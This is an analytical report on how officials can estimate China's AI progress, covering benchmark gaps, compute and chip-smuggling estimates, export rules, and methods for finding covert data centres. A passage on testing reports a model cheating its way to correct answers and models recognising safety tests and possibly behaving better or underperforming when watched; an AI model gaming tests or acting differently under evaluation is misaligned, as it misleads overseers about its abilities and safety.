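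A drop in publication is informative only if the analyst knows why it began. CSET warns that trust-based agreements to regulate AI depend on open access to scientific papers, and a government that decided AGI work was sensitive could stop publication quickly. Companies also stop publishing for commercial reasons. The Special Competitive Studies Project notes that big American firms have become more opaque about their research. A Chinese analyst who took that as proof of a secret American state project would have been wrong, and an American analyst could make the same mistake about companies in Hangzhou. Stronger evidence of a state project would be several competing laboratories ceasing to publish on one topic in the same month, since rivals rarely change their publishing policies together without outside pressure.

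American company leaders have their own reasons to describe China as close or determined. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Scale AI and the software company Palantir pushed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and that each won several lucrative contracts. Wang's figure seems to conflict with the memo's estimate that private American investment was almost nine times China's. Both could be right if Wang meant government or military spending, but an official who heard only one figure would get a badly distorted picture.

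Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke go further and argue that the real race is between American companies, which use fear of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. That is a reason to check the companies' claims, but it doesn't show that they are false, since Chinese laboratories could be getting close to AGI even if American executives profit from saying so.

### Whose goal is it?

The two readings can both be true. CSET's claim about state policy concerns "broadly capable AI", which most governments with an AI strategy want. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Loke and Chan deny that Beijing has organised a race to AGI as Americans usually define it. The public record up to late 2026 fits both claims. Chinese officials support research on general AI among many other things, some Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI, and no published plan or budget shows the state putting AGI ahead of AI adoption.

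An estimate that treats China as having a single intention obscures any difference between the aims of a company such as Zhipu and those of the Politburo. The case for an American sprint is much stronger if the Politburo has decided to race than if only a few companies have. But a Chinese company could reach AGI without any such decision, as an American company might, so Beijing's preference for factory robots is not a reason to worry less about surprise.

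The absence of a public crash programme is moderate evidence that China had no such programme when the analysts looked, but weak evidence about next year, since Chinese leaders could start one without announcing it. Signs of a change might include a Party document that gives AGI a date and a budget, well-known researchers moving to one new institute, or the leading companies ceasing to publish weights at about the same time. Even the last could have an ordinary commercial explanation, such as a price war that leads them all to start charging.

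## Testing the models a rival releases

Because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish their models' weights, American officials can download a Chinese model, run it on their own machines and test it on the same problems as an American one. These tests give the most direct evidence about a rival's AI, and other teams can repeat them to check the results. But they cover only what the rival has chosen to release.

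### From scores to months

Testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. In April 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre tried nine of them on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined until then. CAISI (2026) combined the results by a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who answer questions of unequal difficulty. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

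1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

On the published scale, a model's odds of solving a task rise tenfold with every 400 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93 per cent chance.

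Testers convert a Chinese model's scores into a lag in months by finding when American models were at the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI's trend lines through each country's best models were also roughly eight months apart.

### What CAISI found

DeepSeek's own results were more favorable, putting V4 Pro about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then only two months old, on the benchmarks the company chose to report. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them use problems that are not public. The table gives some of the scores, along with those of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

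| Benchmark (% solved) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; private) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; semi-private) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | – |
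| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 99 |

Mathematics and science questions of this kind no longer separate the models, since all five score near the top. On the software tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test and by 34 on the private one, PortBench. The wider gap does not by itself show that DeepSeek trained its model for the public test, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, drops slightly further between the two tests (from 73 to 41) than DeepSeek V4 Pro does (from 74 to 44). PortBench may simply be better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

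Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The lag was therefore about six months overall and four months in hacking. Zhipu had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI measured it well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. A week later Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking. One test, ExploitBench, scores models on how powerful an attack they can build from each of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the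 best models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers also asked Kimi K3 to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so success does not mean a model could break into a well-run bank. The institutes warn that Kimi K3's overall cyber score is unusually uncertain because they derived it from ExploitBench alone.

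That uncertainty was partly a result of testing quickly. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major release, which would leave even less time for varied tests. A quick assessment is still useful if it gives a wide range and testers replace it later.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that on 17 September CAISI called Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Their own tests at Anthropic found that it could build complete attacks unaided, much as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their conclusion covers only cybersecurity,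 and the comparison with Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic, which sells competing models.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index by a method close to CAISI's. Using data up to December 2025, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared open-weight models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones. Because the best open models are mostly Chinese, readers may easily mistake the four-month figure for an update of the seven-month one.

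The estimated lag also depends on how analysts measure it. Edwards and Emberson found a gap of 8 points on Epoch's index. Epoch AI calculates that the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so gaining 8 points should take about seven months. The lag is only four months if analysts instead count back to the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score. The two estimates differ because scores jump when companies release new models. If an American company releases a model that scores far above earlier ones, the gap in points widens immediately, but the date when American models passed the Chinese level stays the same.

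Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed American models vary with the index used and the way the gap is defined. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01 (2026), put it about five months behind on Epoch's index, but only about a month and a half behind on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 per cent of the weight to agents and short programming problems. These backward-looking gaps measure how long ago American models were at Kimi K3's level. A forward-looking gap measures how long China will take to reach the level of today's best American model. For Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scaling01 forecast a forward-looking gap of about 11 months based on the national trend and just under nine based on the trends of the two fastest Chinese companies.

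Some widely quoted gaps between American and Chinese models are differences in score rather than lengths of time. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. Stanford and Bloomberg Intelligence used different scores, so if an official treated their figures as one series, the gap would appear to have more than tripled between March and May, although both describe it as shrinking.

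| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | China and the United States, many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall; in hacking | About 6 months; about 4 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
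| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | China's time to match Mythos Preview | About 9–11 months |

The broad tests suggest that by mid-2026 Chinese models had reached the level American models reached roughly four to eight months earlier. Claims that China had caught up, as in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), relied mostly on tests where Kimi K3 was strongest, such as building web pages. In a July cyber study, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on narrow tasks but only a seven-month-old one on long attacks. The longer tasks are probably the better guide to progress toward AGI, because AGI would have to carry out extended work.

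An official considering whether to slow American development needs the forward-looking gap. With a backward-looking gap of five months, a six-month pause appears to use up the whole lead, but a forward-looking gap of nine months would leave three months of lead. The forward-looking figure is a forecast and could be wrong. China moved faster in at least one field, where GLM-5.3 was building attacks like those of Mythos Preview after five months.

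### How fast an estimate goes out of date

METR, an American organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks their "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

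On that trend, task length doubles every 3.6 months, so the leader's best model can manage tasks 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long as those of a rival *m* months behind. With a seven-month gap, the leader's tasks are nearly four times as long, so the rival's best model would manage tasks of about seven hours when the leader's managed 27. If the doubling time were seven months, the same gap would mean only a twofold difference. A lead of a given number of months therefore means a larger difference in task length when progress is faster.

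If Chinese models kept to the trend, an agency's year-old measurement of a Chinese model's horizon would now be too low for current Chinese models by a factor of about ten (2^3.33). The agency's estimate of the gap in months between American and Chinese models might still be right, because American models would have improved too. Agencies should therefore record the two figures separately and date both.

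Analysts can use the same method to estimate when a rival's models will reach a threshold defined by a task, such as completing a month-long research project. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours. On METR's trend, American models would be able to complete half of such projects nine or ten months from now, and a rival seven months behind would reach that point in about 16 or 17 months. This assumes that software tasks are a fair guide to research and that the trend continues, neither of which is certain. If a policy depended on the rival's models succeeding nine times in ten, the estimated date would be later.

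### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 set off a "Sputnik moment" because it seemed to contradict many observers' expectation that a shortage of advanced chips would hold Chinese laboratories well back. The United States had restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which was nearly as good as OpenAI's five-week-old o1. The company had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model from which it built R1.

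R1 surprised people because, in Epoch's data, it scored 139 on the index against GPT-4's 126 but took only about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train, roughly a fifth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. GPT-4 was almost two years old when R1 came out, and developers everywhere had since learned to get more out of the same computing power. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which matched R1's score with only slightly more computation.

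Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued at the time that DeepSeek's costs were about what one would expect from the industry's falling costs. Amodei thought R1 largely repeated what OpenAI had done with o1, using a new kind of training for step-by-step reasoning that was still cheap enough for several companies to make fast gains. The $6 million figure also left out the cost of staff, failed experiments and the Nvidia chips DeepSeek had bought.

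R1 scored about three points below o1, or roughly three months of progress at 14 points a year. That lag was shorter than the seven-month average, so the surprise was partly justified. People who compared only the products on sale in January saw China almost level with the United States, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, in December. When o3 went on sale in April, it scored nearly eight points above R1.

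### What released models leave out

Laboratories use their best systems before they release them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. An agency that tests only released models will therefore underestimate a rival's strongest system, which could lead to a missed warning.

How release delays affect the gap depends on which side waits longer. Suppose Chinese models trail by seven months in public, American companies hold theirs back for four months, and Chinese companies hold theirs back for one. The gap between their best internal systems is then ten months. If the delays were reversed, it would be four. The American government can ask its own companies how long they wait, but it doesn't have that access to Chinese companies. The House Homeland Security Committee also notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting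 foreigners' access to its most advanced models, which would leave testers further behind.

Distillation makes test scores overstate how well a rival could do alone, because a company can copy some of a stronger model's abilities without being able to discover the next ones. The House chairmen, drawing partly on a September advisory from three American security agencies, think much of China's apparent progress came from distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States, and ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A benchmark cannot separate the two parts, but it does correctly measure what the finished model can do. An official worried about hackers using GLM-5.3 therefore has no reason to discount its score because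 of distillation.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work. This is plausible, since American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves imitators less to copy. But GLM-5.3, released within about two months of Kimi K3, was strong at hacking, so either Zhipu found another way to teach its model or the explanation is incomplete. Distillation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary catching up. scaling01 estimates that Chinese models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American models' scores since about autumn 2025, but notes that followers have an easier job even without distillation because the leaders have shown what works.

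Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which makes the rival look stronger than it is. Private tests such as PortBench reduce this problem. A model that cheats during a test also looks stronger than it is. When the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the model reached some correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*), so testers who checked only the final answers would have overestimated its ability.

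A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models did. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will seem safer than it is. If it deliberately did worse on hard problems, testers would also underestimate its ability. Chow's evidence is about safety tests, however, and does not show Chinese models doing this.

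Testers may also underestimate an unfamiliar model for the more ordinary reason that they don't get its best performance. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu had written for such problems. CAISI reduces this risk by using the developer's recommended settings and checking that it can reproduce some of the developer's published scores. To keep comparisons fair, it also limits how much text a model may produce on each task, so a state willing to spend more might get better results from the same weights.

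### The classified benchmark

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency 60 days to develop a classified counterpart to CAISI's tests that would measure the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

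The order does not mention foreign models, but its term "AI models" includes them. The NSA could therefore download GLM-5.3 and run it through the same tests, though nothing in the order requires this. Chinese companies are very unlikely to join the voluntary scheme, so in practice the NSA can test Chinese models only after their public release.

Keeping the problems secret prevents developers from training models on them, but outsiders then cannot check the results, as they can with ExploitBench. The process also tests only hacking, where the gap has been narrower than it is overall, so officials should not treat its results as a measure of how close China is to AGI. They would need to date American and Chinese models the same way, too. If the NSA counted an American model from the day it received early access and a Chinese one from the day of its release, the American lead would look a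 month or more longer than in CAISI's figures.

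## Estimating computing capacity and finding hidden sites

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, is the input that outsiders can measure best, because the computers need buildings, electricity and chips that must be made and shipped long before a Chinese company releases a model. Outsiders still infer most of it from indirect evidence, and public estimates for China differ widely.

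### From chips to a training run

Analysts estimate how much computation a training run could involve with one formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's operations per second. Chips fall short of it because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that they achieve.

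Take an illustrative site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 16-bit operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. If the operator achieves 40 per cent of that peak for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the run comes to

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

That is about 15 times the estimate for GPT-4. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 140 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* equates 1.9 gigawatts with the demand of 1.5 million average American homes, so 140 megawatts would supply about 110,000 homes.

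An outsider knows none of these figures exactly. Suppose the true number of chips and their utilisation could each be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. If both errors went the same way, the run could have used as few as 0.8 × 10^26 operations or as many as 12 × 10^26, a 16-fold spread. Independent errors partly cancel out, so if each of these ranges has a 90 per cent chance of containing the truth, the combined 90 per cent range is about 1.2 to 8.3 × 10^26, a sevenfold spread.

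Unknown gains in algorithms widen the range, because a laboratory with better methods gets a stronger model from the same computation. If a rival might have a fivefold gain, like DeepSeek-R1's over GPT-4, that the analyst doesn't know about, its run could be equivalent to as much as 4 × 10^27 operations by older methods. The highest figure is then about 35 times the lowest.

### Reading a data centre from above

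Satellite images help analysts estimate how much power a site can use, and from that how many chips it holds. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a campus in Inner Mongolia this way. Builders started clearing the land in October 2023. In June 2025 the first building was structurally complete, and Epoch AI judged that it was running because coloured streaks appeared on some of its cooling fans. Spinning blades leave these streaks because satellite cameras often record each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026 another building had cooling towers, but there was no water vapour above them, and a crane stood overhead. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

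Epoch AI expresses the result in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. It estimates that the campus had 19,000 H100-equivalents in March and 81,000 in August. An agency still relying on the March image in August would have underestimated the campus's capacity by a factor of about four.

Cooling equipment indicates how much power a building can use, but not which chips are inside. The 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger need 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts each, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's. An analyst who applied the 1.4-kilowatt figure would have estimated about 121,000, roughly 50 percent too many. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used Huawei's documents to establish that the campus has servers designed mainly for large AI models.

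The Horinger campus has an estimated AI capacity of up to 286 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 per cent of the racks are in use, based on reports about the surrounding district rather than on images. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but has only about 7 per cent of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Chips made, imported and smuggled

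Analysts also count chips, because counting buildings misses any that nobody has found. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's biggest AI chip designer, will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, those figures would limit Huawei to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent. An agency watching for a sudden rise in China's compute therefore has good reason to watch memory factories and shipments too.

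Customs records cover legal imports and can also reveal smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

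Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate chip smuggling, which it approaches from both ends of the trade. At the export end, the analysts added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, and got a total of 282,000 H100-equivalents. They guessed that about a quarter of all smuggling becomes public, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. They also lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China. Their median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

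At the Chinese end, they multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, then scaled the result up to account for chips that bypass sellers. This gave a median estimate of about 700,000 chips. Combining the two methods, they estimated that 660,000 chips were smuggled in total through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

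That range is probably too narrow, for two reasons. First, nearly nine tenths of the reported chips come from two uncertain cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia later found about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has proved where the rest went. Second, the two methods may count some of the same chips, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Their errors may therefore not be independent, but averaging the two estimates narrows the range as if they were.

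Other researchers give lower figures. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The ChinaTalk estimate and half of Epoch AI's method both build on the CNAS model, so the rough agreement between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI is weaker evidence than it seems.

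Procurement records provide firmer evidence, but on a much smaller scale. The investigative nonprofit C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts that went through uncredentialed companies. These purchases show that state-linked buyers can get restricted chips, but 56 chips add almost nothing to a national total.

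### How much compute China has at home

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 million depending on the smuggling estimate. A year later, the total is almost certainly higher. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported data from the chip research company SemiAnalysis showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, which would be over a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts a chip.

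Another approach starts from demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much computation Chinese AI services and training runs use, then works back to the number of chips. The result depends heavily on the share of the country's chips running at a given moment, which ChinaTalk assumes is 20 per cent, with a plausible range of 10 to 30 per cent. Changing that share by one percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the stock of the illustrative site. At 10 per cent, the same demand would imply twice as many chips as at 20 per cent.

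Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity vary even more, differing 15-fold according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The paper's own survey of more than 1,000 facilities puts capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Those totals include data centres that store email or process payments. 1.9 million H100-equivalents drawing 1.4 to 2.1 kilowatts each would need only about 3 to 4 gigawatts, so most of China's capacity probably serves other purposes. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their count of verified Chinese systems as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned expansion because they had too little information.

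### Chips that China rents abroad

A Chinese laboratory can also train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any of them. The totals above exclude this rented compute, which may be larger than all the compute located in China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is close to American cloud companies' stock minus what American laboratories rent, so it is a ceiling and not a likely value. The Russian trade site ServerNews relayed an October report in the *South China Morning Post* that gave the equivalent of 1 million H100s for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

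| Source | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Legal imports and Chinese production, end of 2025 | About 1.2 million H100-equivalents (implied) |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled chips, end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| CNAS | Smuggled chips, 2024 only | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| AIAIAI.FYI | Restricted Nvidia chips in China, December 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts |
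| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Rented abroad | 670,000–9 million H100-equivalents |
| ServerNews | Rented abroad, 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents |

An official who sees only one row could conclude that China is short of chips or well supplied, depending on the row. Adding the rows together would not give a reliable total, because they overlap in places and leave gaps in others.

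The largest uncertainty concerns China's use of computers that belong mostly to American companies or their partners. The American government could reduce this uncertainty without spying on China. ChinaTalk argues that officials cannot know how China uses these computers unless cloud companies have to check and report who their customers are, as banks do.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Commerce Department's export office, BIS (2026), announced a rule in November to stop Chinese companies from avoiding chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under American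 arms embargoes. The rule also extends the chips' licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip from the illustrative site scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the limit is 750 chips. That is under 1 per cent of the site's chips, and they would draw only about a megawatt. BIS adds together data centres that pool their resources over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

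A customer who stayed just under the limit could still do useful work. In 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, 750 chips would perform 2.3 × 10^24 operations, more than half of what DeepSeek needed to train R1. A company could do more by renting from several unconnected providers. A provider that doesn't know who ultimately owns its customer may also not realise that it needs a licence.

Licence applications under the rule would also give American officials a record of large Chinese customers, which they have lacked. But AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move training to China and use foreign data centres only to run finished models. Training would then take place where American officials have the least access. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop, so estimates of rented compute from before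 November may soon be badly out of date.

### Ways to look for a hidden site

A covert project is an AI effort whose existence or scale a state tries to hide. An agency can look for one using national technical means, which are remote monitoring methods that don't need the other side's help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews such methods along with others that require access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assesses which methods governments could use soon. The table combines the two papers' assessments.

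| Method | What it could reveal | How a state could evade it | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared imaging | Construction, cooling equipment, waste heat | Build underground; pump heat into a large body of water | Already routine in nuclear monitoring |
| Energy monitoring | Heavy, unexplained electricity use | Put the site inside a power plant | May detect only large sites; needs more research |
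| Customs and financial records | Surges in chip imports or payments | Use domestic or older chips; buy through shell companies | Governments already do similar checks on arms exports and money laundering |
| Inspections | The number of chips at a declared site | Leave the site undeclared | Could start immediately, with the host's permission |
| Chips that report their location | Whether a chip has moved | Extract the chip's secret key and fake its location | Needs better protection against tampering |

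Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres. The supply chain is comparatively easy to watch because few companies make advanced chips, whereas many scattered data centres can work together as one. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they survey still need years of research. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, would add an international registry of chip factories, chips and data centres, and national intelligence agencies would search for anything missing from it.

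A registry started now would have a serious gap because the number of chips already smuggled into China is uncertain. The high and low ends of Epoch AI's estimate differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for thirteen sites of 100,000 chips each. Most smuggled chips probably went to ordinary companies, but an analyst who tried to account for every chip in China could not rule out a covert project from these figures.

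### How large a site could stay hidden, and for how long?

Public sources give few figures on how detectable sites are when they fall between the eight H100s that Scher considers undetectable and the large sites that analysts have already found. Epoch AI could tell from satellite images that Horinger's first building, with about 19,000 H100-equivalents and 42 megawatts, was running. Horinger is a poor test of finding hidden sites, though, because nobody was hiding it. An official ceremony marked the start of work, and a local government announced a filing for one of the buildings. A fair test would measure how often analysts find disguised sites that they have not already heard about.

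Construction gives an agency some warning. Horinger's first building took 20 months from land clearing to operation. But a state could instead convert a warehouse or an existing data centre. Epoch AI allows three months to install the servers in one finished building at Horinger. With a 90-day training run after that, a project with its chips already in storage could finish in about six months. Chinese models trailed American ones by a similar margin, four to eight months, in mid-2026. An American government considering a pause would therefore need to find such a site early in those six months for the discovery to be of much use.

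### Are frontier projects too big to hide?

Wasil and colleagues think remote monitoring could plausibly detect large-scale AI infrastructure, partly because heat is hard to mask. Scher adds that some important improvements to algorithms show their value only at large scale, so a covert team trying to compete with the best laboratories would have to use more chips, which would make it easier to find. Aarne and Petrie accept that some groups would obtain small amounts of unregistered compute, but doubt that this would prevent governments from controlling the most powerful models.

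However, Scher and Thiergart warn that a state trying to evade an agreement would probably spread its training run over many places. It could use sites with about 5,000 chips each, so governments might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Twenty such sites would match the 100,000 chips in the illustrative case, on the optimistic assumption that slow connections between them didn't reduce performance. Each site would draw about 7 megawatts, and together they would use 0.6 per cent of the Chinese capacity that Everlyn and colleagues count.

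Spreading out also gives an agency more chances. If it has a probability *p* of finding each site and the searches are independent, its chance of finding at least one of *n* sites is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the agency has a 5 per cent chance of finding each site, it has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the twenty. If the chance per site is 20 per cent, this rises to 99 per cent. But a 7-megawatt data centre is ordinary in a country with more than 1,000 data centres, and finding one would not reveal the other nineteen or what they were doing. The agency is therefore more likely to see part of a dispersed project and misjudge its purpose than to miss every site.

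The disagreement depends largely on how much compute AGI will take. If it takes millions of chips, a covert project would need several gigawatts, and hiding it would be extremely difficult. If better algorithms reduce the requirement to tens of thousands, a determined state could probably disguise the project among its commercial data centres. Nobody knows which estimate is closer. When an agency says it could detect a dangerous project, it should therefore also say how much compute it assumes the project would need.

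### What the chips are doing

Even a perfect count of chips would show only what a rival could attempt, because companies also use the chips that train models to answer customers' questions, recommend videos and run failed experiments. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving its users, according to Epoch AI. An analyst who assumed that all of it went into developing new models would have overestimated the amount by about a factor of two. Chinese companies with large consumer businesses may divide their chips differently.

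Electricity use could give some clue to what chips are doing, since a long training run tends to draw power more steadily than a service that customers use less at night. But Scher and Thiergart think power readings alone are unlikely to reveal this if a state is trying to conceal it. The operator could change the pattern by running other work alongside the training.

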